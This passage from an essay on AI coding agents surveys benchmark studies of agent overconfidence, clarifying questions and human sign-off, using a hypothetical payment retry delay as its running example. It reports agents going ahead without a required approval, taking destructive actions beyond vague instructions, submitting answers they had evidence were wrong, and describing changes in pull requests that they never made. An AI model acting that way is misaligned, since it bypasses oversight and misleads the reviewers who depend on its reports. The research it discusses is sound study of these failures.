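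Google had an outage of this kind in June 2025. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), engineers had added a feature to a system that checks customers' quotas and released it region by region. The faulty code never ran during the release because it needed a particular policy change to trigger it, and that change came two weeks later. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* describes tens of thousands of outage reports, including some for Spotify and Discord.

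Usage logs can also miss jobs that run once a year. Microsoft found that some of its machines were needed for only a few days a month or at certain times of the year. Before deleting a job that might prepare tax forms, a team would need logs covering more than twelve months. Even complete logs can mislead. *Coverage-Based Debloating for Java Bytecode* (2020) notes that programs can require parts they never execute.

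Security checks are especially easy to misjudge. If no attacker sends malicious data during the trial, a program without the check appears to work just as well and may run slightly faster. *CARVE* (2019) presents a tool that removes unwanted features and sometimes puts replacement code in their place, because a deletion can itself create a vulnerability. Debian's weak keys would have passed a staged release, since they worked normally for their owners.

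Comparing the error rates of the old and new versions also misses some failures. Dauginis and Chen give the example of an engineer who accidentally deletes an endpoint, an address at which a program accepts requests. The new version then has no error rate for that endpoint to compare, and the release system can't tell whether the deletion was intentional. CloudKitchens now also tracks important operations from start to finish across all the programs involved.

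### Old feature flags at DoorDash

The delivery company DoorDash has automated the removal of feature flags that are no longer needed. A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. Engineers use flags to introduce features gradually, run experiments and shut off a feature in an emergency. Once a feature is permanently on, the flag and the code for the "off" case usually serve no purpose. Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, report that DoorDash had more than 56,000 flags, of which 1,659 were stale in May 2026.

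DoorDash calls a flag stale if the code still refers to it, nobody has changed its setting for 90 days, and it is neither retired nor on a list of exceptions. An agent looks up the flag's live setting, searches for every use and proposes a value to make permanent. An engineer must confirm the value before a second agent edits the code. That agent may open a pull request only if the build, the tests and an automatic style check succeed, and the tests run at least 95 percent of the changed lines.

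Looking up a feature flag's current setting matters because it can differ from the default in the code. Chandratre and Datar's company blog post *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* (2026) gives the example of an experiment that reached 60 percent of users before the team abandoned it. The code alone would not show this, and a person has to decide whether to finish the experiment or undo it.

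In the 50 most recent removals, engineers accepted 31 pull requests unchanged and 14 after small revisions. They had to take over the other five, in which the agent had missed some dead code. On average, a removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79, while DoorDash estimates that an engineer would need one to two hours. Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs or regressions from the 50 removals.

This is encouraging, but 50 removals is a small sample for judging a rare failure. If 6 percent of removals caused a problem, there would be almost a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 50. Chandratre and Datar also don't say how long they watched for problems. Flags are also an easier case than the two-second wait, because DoorDash's records show which setting is live and an engineer checks it.

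DoorDash plans to let the system approve low-risk removals without that check, for example when a flag is on for everyone and the code's default is also "on". An emergency switch that nobody has needed yet could fit this description. Unless someone had put it on the list of exceptions, the system could remove it, and the engineers would not find out until they tried to use it.

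## Whether agents know what they are missing and ask

The calculation for the two-second wait starts with an engineer who suspects the wait is there for a reason. Someone who doesn't suspect this has no cause to search the history or ask a colleague. The PRAXIS experiments suggest that agents often don't notice when they lack a project's unwritten knowledge.

To avoid the double charges, an agent would have to notice that it is missing a fact, judge how likely its change is to fail, and ask someone a useful question early enough to use the answer. An agent can do one of these things without the others. It may doubt its change but not know what to ask, or notice a gap and carry on anyway. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which tested agents on vague versions of SWE-bench issues, therefore scored them separately on detecting that an instruction was incomplete, asking about it, and using the answer.

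The quality of the question matters too. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asked for code to "organize" a list. One model asked whether that meant sorting, and in which order. A second first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the sort order. A third asked nothing and sorted the list by ID.

### What it means for an estimate to be good

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Suppose an agent makes ten changes to the shop's code and gives each a 70 percent chance of working. If seven work, the agent is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a reviewer decide which changes to check.

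Suppose a second agent estimates a 99 percent chance of success for each of the seven changes that work and 90 percent for each of the three that fail. Its estimates average 96.3 percent but only 70 percent of its changes work, so it is overconfident by about 26 percentage points. But a reviewer who checks only the three changes with the lowest estimates will find every failure. Researchers call this ability to separate successes from failures discrimination, and often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. The first agent scores 50 percent, the same as chance, and the second scores 100 percent.

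### Estimates before and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. One agent attempted each task, and other agents running the same model estimated its chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22 percent of the tasks, but its average estimate after reading the finished patches was 77 percent. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 percent and predicted 73, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 percent and predicted 61.

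Estimates made before the work tended to discriminate better than those made after it, although the agents making the earlier estimates could only read the code and its history. The earlier estimates scored between 53 and 64 percent on the measure above, compared with 51 to 58 percent for the later ones. These differences could be due to chance, but they went the same way for all three models.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that agents anchor on how plausible a finished patch looks. Before work began on a dark-mode setting in a web browser, an agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the setting's exact name without an outside reference. The patch failed, but an agent that read it had estimated an 82 percent chance of success because the logic seemed sound, without addressing the uncertainty about the name.

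Confidence estimates made during the work gave little warning of failure. Confidence usually fell as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude worked, but it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. A team that called in a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted many attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

Asking the agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate produced the best calibration. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a failing one-line patch an 85 percent chance of success because it followed the pattern of the surrounding code. An agent looking for bugs traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25 percent chance.

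Part of this improvement came from general pessimism. The bug-hunting instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 or 12 points for both good and bad patches. Lowering every estimate improves calibration when most attempts fail, but a simple numerical correction to the ordinary estimates improved it much more. The other two models lowered their estimates more for patches that failed than for patches that worked, as a good reviewer would, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

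The best agents now solve over 99 percent of the tasks in a newer version of this benchmark, according to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*. An agent that always gave itself a 99 percent chance of success would be almost perfectly calibrated on these tasks without being any better at recognising its failures. Success again means only passing tests, so an agent that deleted the two-second wait and predicted success would count as right.

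### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

A single confidence score can be low because the task is hard or because the instructions are incomplete, but only incomplete instructions call for a question to the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore asked agents at every step to score both their confidence in the next action and how much the request left open. If the second score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification.

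He tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed. On the household tasks, agents that reported one figure correctly chose whether to ask 58 percent of the time, averaged across the models, compared with 68 percent for agents that reported two. Results on the shopping tasks varied widely, with GLM-4.7 asking on 83 percent of the incomplete tasks and GPT-5.1 on 11 percent.

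The confidence scores were still too high for every model and method. Matsnev concludes that they can help rank cases but need correcting before anyone reads them as probabilities. The extra questions also seem to have distracted the agents. Average task success across all benchmarks fell from 28.6 to 27.0 percent, and he found that some agents wrote at length about whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to the action.

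Neither figure fits the two-second wait well. If an engineer tells an agent to remove unnecessary delays from the checkout, the request is fairly clear and deleting one line is easy. The agent could honestly report high confidence in the action and little doubt about the request, because the fact it lacks is about the bank.

### HiL-Bench

The most thorough test of asking comes from the data company Scale AI. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 150 programming tasks and 150 tasks that require writing a database query, and had specialists introduce three to five gaps, or "blockers", into each. There are 1,131 blockers in all:

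- In 42 percent, a necessary value is missing. A request to count "quick pit stops" does not say how short a quick stop is.
- In 36 percent, the request has several reasonable meanings, such as which countries belong to the Middle East.
- In 22 percent, two instructions conflict. One requirement gives administrators a special privilege and another source denies it.

The agent must not be able to find or guess the answer. The researchers therefore rejected answers that were common defaults, such as three retries, and squashed the commit history so that agents could not find answers there. They kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking but that at least one model usually solved when given all the answers.

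Many gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about roughly 61 percent of the blockers in the query tasks when it could explore the database, compared with about 11 percent when it had only the written request.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. A language model compares each question with a list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question is specific enough. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

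The benchmark scores questions on precision, the share that address a real blocker, and recall, the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent asks five questions, of which two each resolve a different blocker. Precision is 40 percent and recall is 50 percent. The combined score, called Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.44

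An agent can't score well on this measure by asking about everything. If it asked 50 questions and found four of five blockers, it would score only about 0.15.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts. The models solved almost none of the tasks when they could not ask questions.

| Model | Queries, all information | Queries, could ask | Programming, all information | Programming, could ask |
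|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is large partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task, so it gets no credit for finding three out of four. But the models also missed most of the blockers in the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual choice without recognising it as a gap. That would be dangerous in code that departs from usual practice for a reason.

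Agents did not always ask a question when they noticed a problem. The researchers examined 20 query tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or invented information. In eight of them, the model had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and could have asked a question, but it submitted the answer anyway.

Newer models do far better. The current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7 percent across both kinds of task, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. Opus 4.6 scores 38 percent there but only 24 in the original paper, so changes in the testing may explain some of the rise. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could also have trained models on them. Even so, the best agents no longer fail almost completely, as they did in early 2026.

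A real team usually gives an agent one attempt. If the three attempts at each task are independent, a score of 79.7 percent means that a single attempt succeeds between 41 and 80 percent of the time on average. Claude Fable 5.2's range is almost the same. An agent therefore still gets many tasks wrong even with a well-informed colleague available.

### Teaching agents to ask

One agent can write code while a second monitors its progress for missing information. *Ask or Assume?* (2026), by Edwards and Schuster, tested such a pair on SWE-bench issues with details removed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4 percent of the issues, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent that could ask questions. In the same study, according to Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), agents that could not ask solved 54.8 percent and agents with the full descriptions solved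 70.4 percent, so the pair made up nearly all of the difference.

Timing may be part of the reason. The pair asked mostly in the early and middle stages of a task, while 44 percent of the single agent's questions came late, when it had probably already committed to a design. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) let three models choose whether to ask questions during incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through.

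Separating the search for questions from the decision to ask them also helps. *CONTRA* (October 2026) described a method in which an agent first collects many possible questions and then discards the unnecessary ones. In tests with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, where each method could ask up to five questions, the method scored higher than both *Ask or Assume?* and prompts that left the model to decide.

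Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 HiL-Bench tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each useful question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks it had not seen before. Training only on database queries also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

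This is good evidence that a model can carry some of its skill at asking from one kind of work to another. But both kinds of task came from the same benchmark, with the same simulated colleague and at least three gaps in every task. The model may have learned that something is always missing and that the colleague always knows it. To find out, researchers would have to test it on tasks with no gaps, where it should ask nothing, and with colleagues who sometimes have no answer.

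### Vague instructions and dangerous actions

A wrong guess does more damage when the agent can delete things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on 69 system operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each instruction had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the target and how much harm a mistake could do. The agents worked in isolated test environments without asking for approval at each step.

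In 27 to 46 percent of all runs, depending on the combination of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share was 56 to 68 percent. Vague targets did the most harm. The share of actions that were correct and went no further than they should fell from 67.9 percent when the instruction fully named the target to 8.6 percent when it used the vaguest kind of reference, such as "the old one".

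Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). Ji and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. An agent that finds three old branches can ask which one the user means, but knowing that an action is dangerous does not by itself give the agent a specific question to ask. An instruction to delete the two-second wait would name its target exactly, so this research gives little reason to expect an agent to ask about it.

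The agents used small or inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates would probably be lower for today's best models. The program running the model also affected how often it asked. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8 percent of runs in Codex and 10.5 percent in OpenCode, another agent. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 156 short scenarios. Each scenario gives the model a proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent might move a file to the trash, where the user can restore it, or delete it permanently.

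When the models judged actions in this way, they chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often if the action was irreversible. But when they received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, every model asked less often than its judgements suggested. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The experiment does not explain the drop, because the two settings differed in several ways (the second did not show the proposed action or mention permission). Still, the drop means that an agent saying it would ask first is poor evidence that it will.

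The models made both kinds of mistake. Opus 4.8 acted in 40 percent of the cases where most of the human judges would have stopped, and stopped in 21 percent of the cases where most would have acted. These figures are rough because the judges were three computer science students who often disagreed. Presenting the question differently without changing its meaning shifted one small model's rate of acting by 52.5 points, but Opus 4.8's by only 4.2.

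Given explicit rules, three of the models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97 percent of the time. A team could therefore tell agents to ask before removing any delay, limit or check from the payment code. This rule would cover the two-second wait even if the agent did not notice that it lacked information. To write such a rule, the team needs to know only which parts of its system are dangerous, which is easier than knowing the reason for every line. However, the rules in Pochampally's test applied to single decisions. In SWE-Gate's longer repair tasks, agents broke about a third of the constraints in their instructions.

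### The cost of too many questions

An agent that asked about every odd line would be slower than a person working alone. In *Ask or Assume?*, the pair using Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions on 68.8 percent of tasks, averaging 3.06 questions on each of those tasks. Per 100 tasks, it asked about 210 questions and solved 14.6 more tasks than an agent that could not ask, or about 14 questions for each additional task solved.

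If the shop gave such a system 200 tasks a week and each answer took five minutes, its engineers would spend 35 hours a week answering questions, or about 72 minutes per extra success. That would be worthwhile if each failed task took half a day to repair, but not if someone could fix it in ten minutes. This estimate also measures the benefit only by how many tasks passed their tests, although one question that prevented several hundred double charges could matter more than all the others combined.

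More questions do not necessarily help. According to Vaughan, the pair using another model, Kimi K2.6, averaged 8.71 questions and also solved 69.4 percent of the tasks. The pair using Sonnet seems to have judged well when to ask. It solved 77 percent of the tasks where it asked nothing, about as many as the agent that could not ask.

People also become less careful as requests pile up. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who has approved the last thirty is unlikely to study the next one closely. Asking permission is also a weak way to learn history. If an agent asks "May I remove this two-second wait?", an engineer who joined last year will probably agree. The question "Does anyone know why we wait before retrying a charge?" takes longer to answer, but it might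 reach someone who remembers the bank.

### Questions that nobody can answer

In most of these tests, the researchers removed or obscured a fact they knew, and a simulated person could supply it immediately. HiL-Bench guarantees that each blocker has one correct answer. When an agent asks about a real system's history, there may be nobody who can answer. The engineer who dealt with the bank may have left, and in a case like Fogbank's impurity, nobody ever knew the reason.

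A real colleague can also misunderstand a question and mislead the person asking, as may have happened when Kurt Roeckx wrote to OpenSSL's developers. He would have scored well on these benchmarks because he asked. The simulated colleagues never misunderstand a question, so the tests show little about whether an agent would check a doubtful answer against the code.

In HiL-Bench, an agent that guesses a missing fact wrongly fails the task, so researchers can measure the failure and developers can train on it. But an agent that deletes the two-second wait still completes its task. The results here don't show how often an agent would stop to ask about a line it could remove without any visible problem.

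A test closer to real maintenance would hide a constraint that the requested change does not obviously involve. Some simulated colleagues would know the reason for the constraint, some would remember it wrongly and some would not know it. Colleagues who don't know matter because an agent needs to learn that "I don't know" does not mean the code is unnecessary. An agent can't learn this from HiL-Bench, because its simulated colleague gives the same reply, "irrelevant question", to a badly worded question and to a sensible one about something outside its list.

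## How a change should state what its author does not know

An agent that asks why the online shop waits two seconds before retrying a charge may get no answer. Whoever decides whether to merge its change needs to know what the agent failed to find out, and so does the next contributor who has the same question. An ordinary pull request has a free-text description, where an author can mention such gaps or leave them out. Several formats have separate fields for reasons, assumptions or open questions, although nobody designed them for exactly this purpose.

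### Four existing formats

An architecture decision record is a file of one or two pages, kept with the code, about one important design decision. Michael Nygard coined the term in 2011, according to *Architecture Decision Record*, a page on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. Nygard's article, Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), gives each record a title, context, decision, status and consequences. A team that reverses a decision keeps the old record and marks it "superseded". Nygard wanted to keep newcomers from having to accept or change old decisions blindly. His evidence that the records helped was informal. The company had used them for a little over three months, and all of the six to ten developers who had worked on projects that used them said they appreciated the context.

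Few people would write a whole document about a decision as small as a two-second wait. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes recording smaller decisions in commit messages, using the labelled lines that Git calls trailers. In its example, an author handles expired logins by catching a broad class of errors. The trailers list two rejected options and why they were rejected, a case the author did not test, and a warning not to narrow the error handling without checking how the login service behaves.

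Stetsenko argues that a commit message, unlike a separate document, can't get out of sync with its code. But the message will still describe a constraint after the constraint has stopped applying. Lore is also only a proposal. Stetsenko suggests testing it by having two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one without. With only two teams, the effect of Lore would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between the teams.

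In *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, Zhang and Sun (2026) keep an outsider's code out of the project. The outsider instead submits a package that describes the need, constraints, evidence, rejected options and open questions, and personally confirms its contents. If the project's reviewers accept the package, the project's own agent rewrites the code from scratch. A "provenance map" links each important claim to a test, a file or part of the outsider's session with an agent.

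Zhang and Sun tried the format on seven merged pull requests and scored the results themselves. All seven packages linked claims to evidence. None of the ordinary summaries did, but they had no place for such links. The packages did badly on constraints, which matter most here, because they contained generic limits, such as which files to change, and little specific to the project.

The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 deals with a similar problem. A supplier may have to build a motor controller before anyone has designed the car it will go into. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), an article from a testing and certification company, explains that the supplier writes down assumptions about the missing car, such as its timing and other safety mechanisms, and derives the part's safety requirements from them. A safety manual then lists what the supplier guarantees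 and what the carmaker must guarantee. If the carmaker violates an assumption, the argument that the part is safe no longer holds.

The chip maker Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, likewise requires someone to verify every assumption of use. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes a set of networking modules that customers can combine, and notes that tailoring them requires new tests to match the new assumptions. Ariane 5 might have been saved if the assumption about horizontal speed had been written down and someone had been required to check it against the new trajectory.

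| What a reader needs | Decision record | Lore | Knowledge-based pull request | ISO 26262 part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the choice | Context, decision | First line and body of the message | Motivation and scenarios | Assumed hazards and safety goals |
| Rejected options | No separate field | "Rejected" | Alternatives considered | No separate field |
| Conditions it relies on | Context | "Constraint" | Constraints and non-goals | Assumptions of use and of environment |
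| Source of each claim | No separate field | No separate field | Provenance map | Justification for the assumptions |
| What the author doesn't know | No separate field | "Confidence", "Not-tested" | Open questions | The assumptions themselves |
| Who checks it | People with a stake in the project | Nobody in particular | The outsider, then project reviewers | The carmaker |
| How to undo it | A later record replaces it | "Reversibility" | No separate field | No separate field |
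| Evidence that it works | Comments from six to ten developers | None yet | Seven examples, scored by the inventors | Established practice, but Intertek gives no figures |

Intertek, which sells advice on the standard, reports that most problems in fitting these parts into cars come from violated assumptions rather than technical failures, and that companies often neglect the safety manual. Its experience still suggests that writing assumptions down achieves little unless somebody is responsible for checking them.

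### What the note should contain

None of the four formats has a field for a search that failed, which is often the most useful thing an agent could report. Adding that to the best parts of each gives a note with six parts:

- each belief the change relies on, in words specific enough that someone could show it to be false
- the basis for each belief: the author saw it in the code, ran it, read it in a dated document, heard it from a named person, or inferred it
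- where the author searched and what they did not find
- what would fail if a belief is wrong
- who might know
- how to undo the change, and what undoing it would not repair

Stating the basis for a belief helps a reader judge how far to trust it. A test run against the simulated bank shows only how the simulation behaves, and a document from 2016 shows only what its writer believed in 2016. The reliability of a person's answer depends on whether they understood the question, and that is uncertain even in the well-documented case of Debian's weak keys. Stating the basis is more useful than Lore's "Confidence: high", because agents tend to be overconfident and a single grade for a whole change doesn't show which belief is weak.

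An author who looks for the reason behind a piece of code and finds none should write "no reason found" and list the places searched. "No reason exists" is a much stronger claim and needs its own evidence. In the payment example, finding no reason for the wait was not enough to justify removing it. Stronger evidence could be a message from the person who added the wait, explaining that it was left over from debugging. Even then, someone should check that nothing has come to depend on it.

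Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the checkout, and the agent prepares a change that removes the wait. The company has switched issue trackers since 2017, so the agent can trace the wait to a commit that mentions PAY-88 but cannot read that issue. The table compares a vague note on this change with a complete one.

| Part | Vague note | Complete note |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Removes an unnecessary delay to speed up checkout. | Removes the two-second wait before retrying a failed charge. Do not merge until someone has settled belief 3. |
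| Belief 1 | | No other code in this repository relies on the wait. Basis: seen in the code, by checking everything that calls the retry function. |
| Belief 2 | All tests pass. | The retry code works without the wait. Basis: run on 3 December 2026. The tests use the simulated bank, so they do not show how the real one behaves. |
| Belief 3 | | The real bank handles an immediate retry correctly. Basis: inferred. The bank's developer guide gives no minimum delay, but it dates from March 2016, before the wait. |
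| If a belief is wrong | There may be edge cases. | Belief 1 or 2: retries may fail. Belief 3: customers may pay twice when the connection to the bank falters. |
| Searched, not found | | No reason found for the wait. It first appears in a 2017 commit, "Wait before retrying (PAY-88)". PAY-88 is not in the current issue tracker. Design documents and postmortems do not mention the wait. Amira said on 2 December that she does not know the reason. Not searched, for lack of access: the old tracker, chat and email. |
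| Who might know | Please review carefully. | The author of the 2017 commit, now in another department, or the bank's technical support. Question: "Why did we start waiting before retrying a charge, and does the bank still need it?" |
| Undo | | Revert this commit and release again, which takes about five minutes. This will not refund anyone who has paid twice. |

Everything in the vague note except the word "unnecessary" may be true, but it gives the reviewer nothing definite to check. The complete note reduces the decision to one belief, which anyone who can reach the 2017 author or the bank could settle. It would be too long for a change that renames a variable, so a team could require it only when a change removes or weakens a delay, a limit, a check or some other possible safeguard. Nobody appears to have tested a note with these six parts, so its benefits are a prediction.

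### Reasons that an agent made up

An agent can fill in every field fluently, including the reason for old code. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) had five models explain 100 design decisions from Stack Overflow and GitHub, and compared the models' reasons with those that human experts had given. The models gave 63 to 72 percent of the experts' reasons, but only about 27 percent of the models' arguments matched the experts'. About two-thirds were other arguments that the evaluation classed as helpful, and 2 to 3 percent were potentially misleading.

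Most of the extra arguments were sensible, which is encouraging for someone about to make a decision. The figures are still worrying for someone who wants to know why a team made a decision years ago, because even a sensible argument is a false explanation if nobody considered it at the time. The models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models would probably produce better arguments, but without a record, their explanations of past decisions would still be guesses.

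Models have a better chance of recovering the reasons for a change when they can read the records. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, examined 63 commits from five Java projects. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change, while the need for it and the rejected options were more often in issues and pull requests. In one case, the commit message mentioned only that the project was dropping support for a network feature. A code comment and two issues explained that a bug in Android 4.4 could crash programs that used the feature, and one of the issues listed workarounds the developers had considered.

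Their tool, Argus, picks out the sentences that express a goal, a need or an alternative, and summarises them. On 50 test commits it found 93.2 percent of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4 percent of the sentences it picked were relevant. Its summaries still got good ratings for accuracy against reference summaries. The researchers chose commits that were likely to have recorded reasons, so the results don't show what Argus would write about a wait that nobody had explained.

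A reason is easier to record while someone still has it in mind. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that infers why an engineer wanted a change, mainly from the engineer's conversation with the coding agent and from linked documents. On 121 changes, 88 percent of the purposes ARCTIC listed matched ones that a researcher had identified by hand, and it found 88 percent of the researcher's. The researcher had read much the same material, and a language model judged the matches, so the scores measure how well ARCTIC interprets that material more than how well it identifies what the engineer intended. The conversation about the checkout would contain the reason for removing the wait, but not the reason for adding it in 2017.

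Later readers can mistake a guess for recorded history even when an author states the basis for a belief. If one agent guesses in a commit message that the wait "respects the bank's request limit", the next agent can truthfully give its own basis as "read in a dated document". An author who relies on an earlier note should therefore copy the original basis along with the belief, for example "inferred by an agent in 2026, never confirmed".

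### Boilerplate and too many flags

Agents' descriptions of their own changes usually fit the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used two language models to measure similarity and found that agents' descriptions were slightly closer to the edits than people's were. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found serious mismatches in 1.7 percent of 23,247 pull requests by agents. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for the agent Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot.

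The true rate may be higher, because the automatic score that Gong and colleagues used caught only 55 percent of the mismatches in a sample they checked by hand. They also sorted 432 descriptions with partial or serious mismatches by type. In 45 percent, the agent claimed a change it had not made. In 22 percent it understated the scope, and in 19 percent it left placeholder or generic text. Projects accepted 28 percent of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80 percent of the others. Reviewers therefore seem to reject many pull requests with serious mismatches, though some of these may have been unfinished.

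Both studies compared the description with the code, which tests whether the description is right about what changed but not about why. An agent that removed the wait and called it "an unnecessary delay" would score well even if the code needed it. A team that requires the six-part note should expect some agents to fill it with phrases like "edge cases possible" and "low risk". An automatic check can reject a note that lists no places searched, but it can't measure how well the agent searched them.

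Too many flags are as bad as none. If agents attached five to each of 10,000 changes a year, the shop's engineers would receive about 200 every working day. At Meta, Maddila and colleagues found that 31 percent of AI review comments concerned best practices, compared with 7 percent of human comments, and 2 percent concerned security, compared with 19 percent of human comments. The comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers, because their sample contained only comments that had led to a code change. But an engineer who reads fifteen comments about best practices for each one about security will probably start to skim.

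ARCTIC therefore marks only a few places that need a person's attention. On 208 changes with known problems, at least one of its top five marks was on a real defect about 10 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for Meta's older AI reviewer. Someone who read only the marked places would still miss most of the defects. For the six-part note, a simpler rule is to flag a belief only if nobody has confirmed it and being wrong about it would do serious damage. In the example, only belief 3 meets both conditions.

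### What happens after the flag

A flag should name a recipient and a default action if that person doesn't reply. If a wrong belief would do little harm and the team can reverse the change, a staged release may be enough. If it could cost customers money and a short trial would probably not reveal the problem, the system should block the merge until someone answers. Removing the wait belongs in the second group, and the question should go to whoever wrote the 2017 commit, not to whichever reviewer is free.

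*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) tests whether agents can work under such a system. It turns SWE-bench issues into 250 scenarios in which four or five agents each act for a different person. One agent can edit the code, another reviews it, a third approves changes to particular files, and a fourth runs the tests and submits the patch. In 150 scenarios, a fifth agent responsible for quality, security or the release must also sign off. Each agent has private notes that the others can't read.

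Because of a fault in the experiment's setup, the agents with the extra sign-off could read their notes but not the tables of records that were supposed to support their decisions. This made the experiment more relevant here, because the agents were in the position of an owner who has to approve a change without the evidence.

| Model | Patches that passed the official tests | Teams that completed the process | Extra sign-off withheld, of 150 runs | What usually happened then |
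|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.2% | 78.4% | 52 | The team submitted anyway (49 runs) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.8% | 47.2% | 120 | The team waited until it ran out of turns (114 runs) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.6% | 53.2% | 68 | The team submitted anyway (64 runs) |

Waiting was the safer mistake, but it still left working patches unmerged in 20 of the Claude teams that ran out of turns. A team of people can avoid both mistakes by agreeing in advance how long to wait for an owner and who decides if the owner can't. It should also make merging technically impossible without the required approval, since two of the three models usually went ahead without it.

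Approval was also weak evidence that a patch worked. Among runs that completed the process, between 63 and 81 percent ended with a patch that failed the official tests or could not be applied. Some of these failures were an artefact of the benchmark, whose shortened files began with a comment that the real projects lack. Of the 328 patches that could not be applied, 225 included lines of that comment. Incomplete records also caused problems, because the owners' records often listed only some of the files a change had to touch. In 25 of the 33 runs where a team left required files unchanged, every file it missed was absent from the records, even though the opening message had included them all.

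Once an owner confirms a reason, the team can turn it into a test, so that the next contributor doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, Castle and Rubeck (2026) link every such test to a written rule. When a case exposes a missing rule, a person approves the correct behaviour and the narrowest general rule that the case justifies. An agent then revises the written rules and the code together. If it is unclear whether the agent may change a rule, the agent leaves the files alone and asks. Each new version must pass the selected tests, and a person or a capable model separately compares its results with the written rules.

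They demonstrated the method on a small invented application, using GPT-5.4-mini. Three versions of the program all passed the eight cases that people had approved. On 21 cases the agent had not seen, the version made from the examples alone passed 14, one rebuilt from the written rules passed 17, and one developed step by step with both the examples and the rules passed 16. The demonstration used only one model and one order of cases, so a difference of two or three could easily be chance. But the approved cases alone did not settle how the program should behave, since versions that passed all of them differed on the rest.

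At the shop, the 2017 author might confirm that the bank treats two requests within a second as two purchases. The engineers would then make the simulated bank do the same and add a test that fails if a customer pays twice. They would write the rule beside the test, with who confirmed it and when, and note that it lapses if the bank changes its system. Because the rule concerns the one-second limit and not the two-second wait, someone could shorten the wait to a second and a half, giving customers the slightly faster checkout that the original request was meant to provide.

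### The dispute over human review

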